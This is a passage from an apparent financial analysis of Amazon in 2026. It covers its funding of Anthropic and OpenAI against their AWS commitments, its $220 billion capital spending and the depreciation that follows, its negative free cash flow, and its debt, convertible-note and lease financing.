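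Anthropic's share price on 31 December will determine the size of the gain. Terrats (2026), in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

Future quarters could bring losses just as large. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. A stake of that size would have been worth $210 billion at the close of the first day of trading. Each 10% move in the share price would change Amazon's pre-tax profit by $21 billion, three-quarters of its record quarterly operating income. The effect could be larger, because Amazon's notes and preferred stock in March were worth almost 20% of Anthropic's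 valuation then. Sales of new shares have since diluted that percentage, and the cap may not count every type of security.

### The circularity objection

Critics object that Amazon is paying for part of its own growth by giving money to AI labs that promise to spend it on AWS, then presenting the contracts as evidence of demand. The Decoder described Anthropic's commitment of more than $100 billion as made in exchange for Amazon's April investment. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* called that deal nearly identical to Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI two months earlier.

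The table compares Amazon's funding with the contracts, in billions of dollars.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment so far | 18 | 15 |
| Further investment under existing agreements | Up to 15 | 35 |
| Commitments to AWS | At least 110 | 138 |
| Amazon's total possible funding as a share of the commitments | 30% | 36% |

The $18 billion consists of the $8 billion in notes and two $5 billion purchases of preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic can draw the remaining $15 billion only as Amazon reaches agreed milestones in delivering computing capacity, and it gives Amazon notes or shares in return. The arrangement would end in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Amazon must invest the remaining $35 billion in OpenAI if OpenAI reaches certain milestones or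 lists its shares in the United States, subject to other conditions. That agreement ends if Amazon has not invested the money by the end of 2028.

#### Following one dollar

Suppose Amazon buys one dollar of new Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends that dollar on AWS.

| Transaction | Amazon's accounts | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys the shares | Cash falls by $1, and investments rise by $1 | Cash and shareholders' equity rise by $1, with no revenue |
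| Anthropic pays for computing | Cash and AWS sales rise by $1, and operating income rises by about 39 cents | Cash falls by $1, and costs rise by $1 |

AWS earned an average operating profit of 39 cents on each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The other 61 cents covered the cost of the service, including electricity, staff and server depreciation.

Amazon now has its dollar back, minus the cost of providing the service, and owns a dollar's worth of Anthropic shares. AWS has made a real sale, since Anthropic needed the computing and was using more than a million Trainium2 chips by April. In economic terms, however, Amazon has traded computing for shares, and its return depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

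Amazon accounts for Anthropic's payments to AWS separately from its own shares in Anthropic. The payments increase AWS's sales and operating income. If the shares later become worthless, Amazon records the loss outside operating income, so AWS's past margins don't change.

Free cash flow includes Anthropic's payment to AWS but excludes Amazon's purchase of Anthropic shares. Amazon invested at least $25 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI in the twelve months through September 2026. Counting those investments as spending would increase the $42.4 billion free cash outflow to at least $67.4 billion.

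#### The labs' own revenue

Anthropic's sales to its own customers are the best answer to the objection. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 47% from the second quarter, while its computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion across all suppliers. Revenue was about six times the quarterly average of its minimum commitment to Amazon. Anthropic could therefore have paid its AWS bill with customers' money, although it also had salaries and other costs to cover.

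Anthropic got 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude through a provider such as AWS. Amazon said in April that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS. When one of them pays for Claude through Bedrock and Anthropic spends its share of the payment on AWS servers, the same money can add to AWS's sales twice. This overlap is much less worrying than a sale that depends on Amazon's own investment, because the money comes from a customer with a use for the product.

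Anthropic's net loss in the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar securities. Anthropic may have to exchange the notes for shares, so they become more valuable when its shares do. The increase is a gain for the noteholder and counts as a loss for Anthropic. Without these changes, the loss was about $8.3 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion.

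Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs are also growing faster than its sales, and rose about 77% from the second quarter to the third. The company has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure from all suppliers. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic needs further growth or investors' money to pay for everything it has ordered.

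OpenAI's position is harder to assess because it has not published comparable accounts. It has committed to spend more on AWS than Anthropic's minimum, and Amazon may also provide more funding to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Anthropic's strong revenue therefore addresses the objection for less than half of the money involved.

#### Money from other investors

Anthropic has plenty of money from sources other than Amazon. At the end of September, before its IPO, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Amazon's total investment in Anthropic equaled about 14% of that, and Amazon contributed $5 billion, or about 8%, of the $65 billion funding round. Anthropic could probably have paid AWS even if Amazon had stayed out of that round.

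Some of the other investors are suppliers too. Rijo's account of the IPO documents describes $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets and $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom that help pay Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which accumulates instead of being paid in cash. Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the IPO price. Financing from several suppliers spreads the risk among them, but it isn't independent evidence that the computing is worth its price. The share purchases by public investors in November are better evidence, since most of those investors have no servers or chips to sell to Anthropic.

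#### The size of Amazon's investments

Amazon's possible funding comes to $83 billion, about a third of the two labs' $248 billion in commitments, so at least two-thirds of the money must come from elsewhere. The proportion is lower for Anthropic's current contract alone, because the original $8 billion came before it. The $10 billion Amazon invested in 2026 and the $15 billion still available equal 23% of the contract's $110 billion minimum.

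This comparison may understate the circular part in the near term, because the investments arrive early and the contracts run for years. The $25 billion that Amazon put into Anthropic and OpenAI over twelve months could cover more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments, and is about as large as AWS's entire AI run rate in the second quarter of 2026. The labs probably had not spent all of it on AWS yet, given Anthropic's cash and the slow start of OpenAI's Trainium commitment. But the investments were large enough to have contributed noticeably to AWS's growth, and Amazon does not disclose how much revenue it receives from companies it invests in.

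The investments also concentrate Amazon's risk. If demand for the labs' models weakened, AWS could lose sales while Amazon's investments in the labs lost value, and the labs might have trouble paying for even the contracts they cannot cancel. Amazon says in its filing that its maximum loss on such investments is generally limited to their recorded value and any future funding commitments. That limit does not include losses on the data centers and chips Amazon is buying to serve the same customers.

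## Capital spending of $220 billion and the depreciation that follows

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips, warehouses and other long-lived assets, 71% more than the $128.3 billion it spent in 2025. By September it had spent more than three-quarters of that, but most of the cost has yet to appear on the income statement. Once everything bought in 2026 is in use, depreciation on it will probably be $24 billion to $36 billion a year. Shares, ratios and estimates below are calculated from reported figures unless a source is named.

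### From $200 billion to $220 billion

In February, with its fourth-quarter results, Amazon said it expected capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026, citing AI, chips, robotics and low-orbit satellites. It raised the figure to $220 billion in July. In October it kept that figure and said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

Fortune (2026) attributes the $20 billion increase in July to higher memory costs, and CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026) attributes it to the prices of data center components, including memory. AI servers need a lot of memory to hold a model while it runs, so when memory prices rise, each server costs more without doing any more work. If prices account for the whole increase, Amazon's $220 billion buys only what it had expected to get for $200 billion in February, and 56% is a fairer measure of how much its purchases have grown since 2025.

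The higher prices will also reduce later profits, because an extra $20 billion spread over five years adds $4 billion a year to depreciation. AWS can recover some of this by charging more in new contracts, but not in existing ones.

Amazon has not said how much capital it will spend in 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that when an analyst asked in October how much capital AWS's expected growth would require, Jassy answered only that "it's meaningful". Millward reports that Amazon has planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters, so management presumably has a figure and chose not to publish it. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. If Amazon's share stayed at its 2026 level of 30%, it would spend about $300 billion.

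### What the money buys

Most of the capital spending goes to AWS. Fitzgerald puts AWS's capital spending at $51.1 billion in the third quarter and the whole company's at $78.7 billion. The company-wide figure includes assets acquired under finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Fitzgerald gives AWS's share as more than 73%, but $51.1 billion is 65% of $78.7 billion. Either percentage is far above AWS's ten-year average share of 44%.

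That leaves about $28 billion for everything else in a single quarter. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the equivalent figure for the second quarter was about $11 billion, and spending on warehouses, robots and satellites probably didn't rise that much in three months. The AWS figure may count equipment when it arrives, while the company total counts it when Amazon pays. In that case, part of the $28 billion was payment for AWS equipment delivered earlier.

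D'Innocenzio lists robots and satellites among the items outside AI data centers. The satellites are for Amazon Leo, which had launched 180 by February. As of that month, Amazon planned more than 20 launches in 2026 and more than 30 in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*.

Amazon's accounting for Leo's launch costs will change as the service starts selling. Amazon explains in the notes to its 2025 accounts that it pays deposits for rocket launches and charges them against profit when each rocket takes off. Once Leo is commercially viable, Amazon will record the deposits as property under construction. Launch costs should then reach the income statement gradually, as depreciation, which would raise profit in the early years even if Amazon's spending on rockets didn't change.

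According to Amazon's accounts, the original cost of its servers and networking equipment rose by $59.3 billion in 2025, to $172.5 billion, and that of its land and buildings rose by $32.1 billion, to $155.1 billion.

### An unusually large third quarter

Amazon paid $77.3 billion for property and equipment in the third quarter. It received about $1.4 billion from selling old equipment and from incentives, such as cash and tax credits from governments. The difference, $75.9 billion, is its reported capital spending for the quarter.

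The $220 billion plan is for capital spending net of receipts. According to MarketBeat, management gave first-quarter "cash CapEx" of $43.2 billion, which matches Amazon's purchases minus its receipts. The table compares the plan with spending so far, in billions of dollars.

| 2026 | Purchases | Sale proceeds and incentives | Net capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 44.2 | 1.0 | 43.2 |
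| Second quarter | 54.2 | 1.1 | 53.1 |
| Third quarter | 77.3 | 1.4 | 75.9 |
| Nine months | 175.7 | 3.5 | 172.2 |
| Fourth quarter, implied by the plan | | | 47.8 |
| Full year, planned | | | 220 |

Capital spending rose 43% from the second quarter to the third, and the unchanged plan implies that it will fall 37% in the fourth, to about $48 billion. That would still be roughly 25% more than the $38.5 billion of a year earlier. But a drop of $28 billion in one quarter would be odd for a company that says it cannot build fast enough and will spend more next year. The management comments on the plan that Millward and Fitzgerald quote do not explain the drop.

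The most likely explanation is the timing of payments. During the first half of 2026, the value of equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for grew by $20.6 billion, with more than half of the increase in the second quarter (Amazon). When Amazon raised its spending plan in July, it had about $124 billion left to spend in the second half, or an average of $62 billion a quarter. If it also paid $14 billion of those outstanding bills in the third quarter, the total would be almost exactly $75.9 billion, and fourth-quarter spending would be correspondingly lower.

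The timing of payments seems a better explanation than Amazon exceeding its plan, though Amazon has not confirmed this. Another quarter of spending like the third would bring the year's total to $248 billion. "Approximately $220 billion" leaves room for an overshoot of a few billion dollars, but hardly for one of $28 billion, and Jassy repeated the figure four weeks into the fourth quarter.

### The other large spenders

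Amazon has the largest plan of the four companies. The table gives Fitzgerald's compilation of their 2026 plans, in billions of dollars.

| | Start of the year | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |

Alphabet's and Meta's plans imply that their capital spending will rise in the fourth quarter, while Amazon's plan implies a fall. Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion, up from $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion, up from $34.9 billion. An industry-wide seasonal slowdown in construction therefore wouldn't explain a fall in Amazon's spending.

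Microsoft lowered its plan because of late deliveries from outside suppliers. Amazon depends less on such suppliers. Jassy said in October that AWS owns most of its capacity or holds it on long leases. He also said that a cloud provider that uses "neoclouds", younger companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, earns an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one that leases data centers for the long term (Millward). He did not show how he calculated the difference. Renting does give a company some protection in exchange for the lower margin, because it can return capacity rented for two years if demand disappoints, which it could not do with servers it had bought.

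Capital spending excludes assets that Amazon rents under operating leases. Amazon took on $13.9 billion of these assets in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion a year earlier. The rent counts as an operating expense.

### How $10 billion of servers reaches the income statement

Amazon spreads depreciation evenly over an asset's life, so buying $10 billion of servers with a five-year life uses $10 billion of cash at once and reduces operating income by $0.5 billion in each of the next 20 quarters.

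The costs of a building boom take longer to arrive than a single purchase suggests. Suppose instead that Amazon buys $10 billion of servers at the start of every quarter. The table shows the amounts for each quarter in billions of dollars.

| | 1st quarter | 4th quarter | 8th quarter | 20th quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash spent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Depreciation | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

If a company buys servers at a steady rate and depreciates them over five years, depreciation after one year is only a fifth of spending. It catches up after five years, when the oldest servers become fully depreciated as fast as the company buys new ones. If spending grows every year, as Amazon's has, depreciation stays below spending for longer.

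Depreciation also starts only when an asset is ready for use. A half-built data center uses cash but, apart from smaller running costs, doesn't reduce operating income. Amazon records such assets as construction in progress. At the end of 2025 they had cost $71.7 billion, up from $46.6 billion a year earlier, according to Amazon (2026). That was 13% of the original cost of all its property and equipment, and equal to more than half of its capital spending for the year.

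Depreciation can also begin before the cash leaves, if Amazon installs a server before paying the supplier. Amazon added $20.6 billion to its unpaid equipment in six months, so this must be happening on a fair scale, although much of that equipment may have been waiting for a building.

### Useful lives

How much Amazon charges each year depends on how long it expects its assets to last. Amazon used these estimates at the end of 2025:

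| Asset | Estimated useful life |
|---|---|
| Buildings | Up to 40 years |
| Servers and networking equipment | 5 to 6 years |
| Heavy equipment, mainly for data centers and warehouses | 10 to 13 years |
| Other equipment, mainly for warehouses | 3 to 10 years |

In January 2024 Amazon lengthened the estimated life of its servers from five years to six. In January 2025 it went back to five for some servers and networking equipment, because technology was developing faster, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". The second change added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion, or 10 cents a share. Most of the effect fell on AWS, and the full $1.4 billion was equal to about 3% of AWS's operating income for the year.

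Shortening the useful life of equipment already in use raises the annual depreciation charge sharply, because Amazon must spread the remaining cost over fewer years. For example, if $10 billion of servers are two years old and had an expected life of six years, Amazon has charged $3.3 billion so far and would charge the other $6.7 billion over four more years, at $1.67 billion a year. If it cuts the total life to five years, only three years remain, and the annual charge rises by a third, to $2.22 billion.

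In January 2025, Amazon also lengthened the useful life of some heavy equipment from 10 years to as many as 13. That change lowered depreciation, so the combined effect of that month's revisions was less than the $1.4 billion.

Amazon's estimates of its servers' useful lives are no longer than Alphabet's. Alphabet's management said in October that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, according to Fitzgerald. Critics argue that AI chips lose their value sooner. If an asset loses its value early, Amazon has to write it down instead of continuing to depreciate it on schedule. It did this in the fourth quarter of 2025 with $610 million of assets, mainly connected to physical stores.

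### Depreciation now

The depreciation line in Amazon's cash flow statement was $20.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The line also covers the use of leased property and films and music that Amazon has paid to make or license, so it does not show the cost of servers and buildings alone.

The balance sheet allows a rough estimate of the narrower figure. Amazon's property and equipment, after depreciation, was worth $357.0 billion at the end of 2025. Over the next six months the company added about $119 billion:

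- $96.3 billion of net capital spending
- $20.6 billion of further equipment that it had received but not paid for
- $2.1 billion of assets under finance leases

Without depreciation, the balance would have reached $476 billion. It was $446.0 billion (Amazon), and depreciation should account for most of the $30 billion difference. Exchange rates and write-downs also affect the balance, so the estimate could be off by a few billion dollars.

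On this estimate, depreciation of property and equipment was about $15 billion a quarter, while net capital spending averaged $48 billion. The record operating margin therefore reflects equipment costs from a period when Amazon was buying much less.

Part of the increase in depreciation already appears in Amazon's technology and infrastructure expense, which includes depreciation on servers and data centers as well as engineers' pay and electricity. That expense was $33.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 22% from a year earlier. Total sales grew 20%, with help from Prime Day.

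### The yearly cost of the 2026 purchases

Amazon does not publish a depreciation forecast, but its figures support an estimate if we guess what the $220 billion buys. The table divides the money among asset types in proportion to how much each grew in 2025, leaving out construction in progress and a small miscellaneous category. It then applies the shortest and longest useful lives in Amazon's published ranges. Amazon gives only a maximum for buildings, 40 years, so both cases use that. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

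| | Assumed spending | Yearly charge, shortest lives | Yearly charge, longest lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking equipment | 113.9 | 22.8 | 19.0 |
| Land and buildings | 61.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Heavy equipment | 25.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Other equipment | 18.9 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Total | 220.0 | 33.2 | 24.4 |

Servers make up about half of the assumed spending but between two-thirds and four-fifths of the annual depreciation. Changing their expected life by one year would change annual depreciation on the 2026 purchases alone by $3.8 billion, nearly three times the cost of the 2025 revision.

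The assumed share for servers is probably too low, because Amazon's 2025 figures are net of retired equipment and servers wear out faster than buildings. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment. If Amazon spent the same share of its $220 billion this way, the yearly charge would be $28 billion to $36 billion. Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery equipment, which Alphabet does not, so its true share may lie between the assumed one and Alphabet's 65%.

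Across both versions, the depreciation charge of $24 billion to $36 billion equals 23% to 35% of Amazon's operating income for the twelve months through September. Profit will not fall by that amount, because customers will pay to use the new equipment and some of the charge is already in the 2026 results. Servers that arrived early in the year were in use within months. Equipment that Amazon bought around 2020 and 2021 is also reaching the end of its accounting life and will stop reducing profit, but those purchases were far smaller and will offset only a small part of the new charge.

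If Amazon spent as much in 2027 as in 2026, the two years' purchases would together add $49 billion to $72 billion a year in depreciation, and it intends to spend more in 2027. Most of the depreciation on servers should begin within a few quarters of each purchase, but depreciation on buildings will take longer to begin. Because data centers have a two-year lead time, some of Amazon's 2026 construction spending will not start to reduce profit until 2028.

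## Free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion and how the shortfall is financed

In the twelve months through September 2026, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion of cash, and the company paid about $210.7 billion for property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was about minus $33.5 billion. Amazon has covered the gap by borrowing, and its long-term debt nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. In those six months it also invested in other companies an amount equal to more than half of what it borrowed. Free cash flow excludes those investments. Single-quarter figures, ratios and estimates below are calculated from reported figures.

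### How the figure turned negative

A year earlier, operating cash flow of $130.7 billion more than covered purchases of $115.9 billion. Operating cash flow then rose by $37.6 billion, or 29%, while purchases rose by $94.8 billion, or 82%, which is about $2.50 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow. If purchases had also grown 29%, free cash flow would have been about $19 billion instead of minus $42.4 billion.

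The table gives the twelve-month totals and the free cash flow of each quarter on its own, in billions of dollars.

| Period ending | Operating cash flow, twelve months | Net purchases, twelve months | Free cash flow, twelve months | Free cash flow, latest quarter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 | −17.2 |
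| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 | −7.7 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | −33.5 |

Amazon's free cash flow for the third quarter alone was minus $33.5 billion, a figure that is not in the company's headlines but follows from its twelve-month totals. The twelve-month total fell by $34.8 billion between June and September, as the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025, which had contributed $1.3 billion. The new quarter's free cash flow was therefore $1.3 billion minus $34.8 billion. Subtracting the quarter's capital spending of $75.9 billion from its operating cash flow of $42.4 billion (coincidentally the same size as the twelve-month outflow) gives the same result.

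The drop in free cash flow between June and September was less sudden than it looks. In the year to June, Amazon's unpaid bills for equipment it had already received grew by $29.3 billion (Amazon). If the company had paid for this equipment on arrival, free cash flow for that year would have been about minus $36.9 billion instead of minus $7.6 billion. Amazon probably paid some of those bills in the third quarter, which added to that quarter's outflow.

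### Why the total could keep falling

Twelve-month free cash flow will fall in the fourth quarter of 2026 unless Amazon generates at least $16.0 billion in that quarter, the amount it generated a year earlier. If fourth-quarter operating cash flow grows 19% from a year earlier, as it did in the third quarter, it will reach about $65 billion. Capital spending above $49 billion, which is 35% less than Amazon spent in the third quarter, would then lower the twelve-month total. If capital spending were $55 billion, the total would fall to about minus $48 billion.

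Amazon's plan for the year implies fourth-quarter spending of about $48 billion, which would leave twelve-month free cash flow roughly unchanged. The first two quarters of 2026 were both negative, so they will be easier to match when they drop out of the total in 2027. But Amazon intends to spend more in 2027, and the third quarter's outflow of $33.5 billion will stay in the total until the results for the September 2027 quarter.

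### The earlier negative spell, and Amazon's rivals

Free cash flow was also negative in 2021 and 2022, at minus $9.1 billion and minus $11.6 billion, after Amazon greatly expanded its warehouses during the pandemic. It had recovered to $38.2 billion by 2024, according to Amazon (2026).

Profit was weak in the earlier episode. *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings* (Thrift, 2026) puts the operating margin at 2.4% for 2022, compared with 13.9% in the latest quarter. Amazon recovered by earning more from the warehouses it had built and by cutting capital spending in 2023. This time profit is already high and management plans to increase capital spending, so recovery depends on operating cash flow growing faster than that spending.

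The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the AI building boom had also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. D'Innocenzio notes that Alphabet burned through more cash in its latest quarter.

### What free cash flow leaves out

Leasing can make free cash flow look better without reducing what a company owes. Suppose Amazon can buy a data center building for $3 billion or rent it for $300 million a year over 15 years. Buying reduces free cash flow by $3 billion at once. Renting it under an operating lease reduces free cash flow by $300 million in the first year, although the payments add up to $4.5 billion.

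Amazon's free cash flow excludes most of the cost of equipment acquired under finance leases. The equipment does not count as a purchase, and repayments of principal count as financing activities, so only the interest reduces operating cash flow. The omission is small, since Amazon acquired $4.0 billion of property and equipment this way in the year to June, compared with $169.0 billion of net purchases. Operating leases matter more, as Amazon took on $24.9 billion of assets under them in the same year, up from $16.7 billion the year before.

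Immediate tax deductions raise operating cash flow in the year a company buys equipment and lower it in later years. Since a change of law in July 2025, US companies can again deduct the full price of much new equipment in the year they start using it. With a 21% federal tax rate, $10 billion of servers can save $2.1 billion of tax in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same total, at $0.42 billion a year.

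Amazon now pays far less tax in cash than it charges against profit. In the first half of 2026 it charged $27.8 billion and paid $4.0 billion, compared with $7.2 billion and $5.6 billion a year earlier. Thrift reports that $15.9 billion of the 2026 charge came mainly from the rise in Anthropic's value, on which Amazon would normally owe nothing until it sells its stake. The other $11.9 billion was still about three times the cash payment. Equipment deductions probably account for much of the remaining gap, though other deductions and the timing of tax instalments also affect it. When equipment purchases stop growing, new deductions will shrink relative to profit, and cash taxes should rise closer to the tax charge.

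Advance payments from customers can also raise free cash flow before a company has earned the money. If an AI lab paid AWS $5 billion now for computing it would use over several years, operating cash flow would rise by $5 billion immediately, and Amazon would still have to provide the service. But changes in Amazon's unearned revenue, where it records such payments, reduced operating cash flow by $0.7 billion in the year to June.

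Money owed to Amazon grew much faster, and increases in "accounts receivable, net and other" used $21.4 billion of operating cash in the year to June, up from $4.6 billion. The line includes more than AWS customers' unpaid bills, so it does not show how much cloud growth contributed. Part of this cash will arrive later if customers pay on time.

Paying employees in shares has the opposite effect, because it uses no cash. Amazon added back $19.3 billion of share-based pay in the year to June. If it had paid that amount in cash, free cash flow would have been about minus $27 billion instead of minus $7.6 billion, before any effect on tax.

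### Growth and replacement

Free cash flow subtracts the money spent on a new server whether it replaces a worn-out one or serves a new customer. An owner would want to know how much cash Amazon could produce if it only maintained what it has, but the company does not publish how its capital spending divides between replacement and growth.

Depreciation is a rough proxy for the cost of replacing existing property and equipment. By the previous section's estimate, Amazon's depreciation was about $15 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, or $60 billion a year. If replacement cost that much, it would leave $108 billion of the latest $168.3 billion in operating cash flow. On this assumption, the existing business generates plenty of cash, and Amazon spends all of it on expansion.

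The $108 billion overstates what Amazon could keep. Replacement servers cost more than the originals because memory prices have risen, and AI chips may stop being useful before they are fully depreciated. Lower spending would also reduce Amazon's tax deductions. Amazon can't simply stop expanding, because it has signed contracts to deliver capacity it hasn't built yet. At the end of 2025, it also had $84.8 billion of non-cancellable purchase obligations, such as long-term energy contracts.

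In a letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Jassy, cites AWS's early growth as a precedent, since it also raised capital spending and held down free cash flow. At a planning review in 2014, a senior leader asked, "Tell me again why we’re doing this business?" AWS now supplies most of Amazon's operating income. This history is a good reason not to treat negative free cash flow as proof of a bad investment. It is weaker evidence that the current spending will pay off, because Jassy chose a successful example and Amazon is now spending far more.

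### Neither a loss nor insolvency

Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months, but its operations were still profitable, with operating income of $104.4 billion.

A company is insolvent if it cannot pay its debts when they fall due or if it owes more than it owns. At the end of June, Amazon had assets of $1,095.7 billion and liabilities of $544.1 billion. The assets included $284.1 billion in a category that contains its stakes in private companies such as Anthropic, as Thrift notes. Those stakes are hard to value and were hard to sell, but even if the whole category had been worthless, Amazon's assets would have exceeded its liabilities by $267 billion. Amazon also had $249.3 billion in cash and other assets that it expected to turn into cash within a year, slightly more than the $241.3 billion of liabilities due in that time.

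Negative free cash flow makes Amazon more dependent on lenders. If lenders demanded much higher interest, the company would have to draw on its reserves, sell investments or build more slowly. Building more slowly could mean missing commitments to AWS customers.

### What the borrowing paid for

The cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 shows how Amazon covered its spending. Amounts are in billions of dollars and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

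| January–June 2026 | Cash in or out |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 71.4 |
| Net purchases of property and equipment | −96.3 |
| Acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items | −39.8 |
| Purchases of marketable securities, minus sales | −7.4 |
| New long-term debt | 67.0 |
| Repayments of long-term debt | −2.8 |
| Short-term debt, leases, currency effects and other items | −1.4 |
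| Change in cash | −9.2 |

Amazon took on $67.0 billion of new debt in these six months, far more than it needed to cover its negative free cash flow of $24.9 billion. Most of the difference is explained by the $39.8 billion it spent on acquisitions and stakes, including about $25 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI together. Amazon therefore borrowed both to build data centers, as is commonly said, and to invest in the companies that will rent them.

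Thrift points out that Amazon's cash fell from $86.8 billion to $78.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Its marketable securities, which it can sell quickly, rose by almost the same amount, so the total stayed at $123.0 billion. Long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. Cash and securities exceeded long-term debt by $57 billion at the end of 2025, but were $6 billion below it six months later.

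### Bonds and interest

Amazon raised $14.9 billion from long-term debt in the second half of 2025 and $53.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q* (2026). It raised another $13.6 billion in the second quarter. The company borrowed in dollars, euros, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars, which gave it access to more lenders than the American market alone.

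In July, Amazon returned to the bond market and raised at least $25 billion in an eight-part sale. Stanciuc (2026) calls this the company's biggest bond sale of the year in *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*. Amazon had raised more than twice as much in the first quarter, so this can be true only if the first-quarter total came from several smaller sales. The July sale would have covered about three-quarters of the third quarter's free cash outflow.

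Amazon has raised about $120 billion of long-term debt since mid-2025, including a $13 billion sale in December. Adding the July and December sales to the June balance gives about $167 billion of debt, before any repayments since June, which is close to one year of operating cash flow. At the end of 2025, debt equaled less than half a year of operating cash flow.

Amazon's interest expense is still small relative to its operating income. It was $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier, and operating income was 21 times as large. At an annual rate, the expense equaled about 4% of long-term debt. This is only a rough guide to Amazon's borrowing rate, because interest expense includes some lease costs and excludes interest added to the cost of unfinished buildings. Amazon also earned $1.3 billion of interest on its cash and securities that quarter, which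 roughly offset the expense.

Amazon raised $15.4 billion from short-term debt and similar sources in the first half of 2026 and repaid $15.7 billion, so short-term borrowing did not finance the expansion.

### The $13 billion of convertible notes

In December, Amazon instead sold convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares or for their value in cash. Investors accept a lower interest rate in return for a chance to profit from a rising share price. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026), the notes pay 0.75% a year and mature on 15 January 2030. Each $1,000 of notes converts into the value of 2.9306 shares, so conversion is worthwhile when the share price exceeds $341.23, about 30% above the price of $262.48 on the day Amazon set the terms.

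If the shares were worth $400 at maturity, for example, each $1,000 note would be worth $1,172. Amazon would repay the $1,000 in cash and provide the other $172 in cash or shares, at a total cost of $2.2 billion across all the notes.

To protect its shareholders from that cost, Amazon arranged "capped calls", contracts under which banks reimburse it for the excess up to a share price of $524.96. At a share price of $400, the contracts would offset the whole $2.2 billion. At $600, each note would be worth $758 more than its face value, and the contracts would cover $538 of this. Amazon and its shareholders would bear the remaining $220 a note, or $2.9 billion in total.

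The convertible notes cost Amazon much more than their 0.75% interest rate because it also spent about $1.4 billion on capped calls. After that cost and the banks' fees, Amazon keeps about $11.6 billion of the $13 billion but must repay the full amount. Counting the difference as a financing cost brings the rate to about 4.6% a year, as long as the share price stays below the cap. The notes' advantage is that little of this cost is regular interest, which comes to $97.5 million a year.

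Amazon's $13 billion convertible bond sale closed on 4 December, according to *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale* (Hürriyet Daily News) plausibly links the sale to the expansion of AI infrastructure, but Second Order by TKN notes that the filing assigns none of the money to data centers. Amazon reserved the right to use it for capital spending, debt repayment, acquisitions and investments.

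### Leases that have not begun

At the end of 2025, Amazon owed more in future payments on leases already in force and similar arrangements ($131.4 billion) than on long-term debt ($108.2 billion, including interest). It had also signed leases worth $96.4 billion that had not yet begun, typically because a building was unfinished or the owner had not handed it over.

Companies generally record a lease as a liability only when they gain the use of the property, so the $96.4 billion was not on Amazon's balance sheet. The contracts cover data centers, warehouses and other property, and Amazon does not disclose how much is for each. Payments of $5.8 billion are due in 2026, $9.1 billion in 2027 and $61.7 billion after 2030. As the leases begin, most of the rent will probably reduce operating cash flow, even if capital spending falls.

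### How long Amazon could keep going

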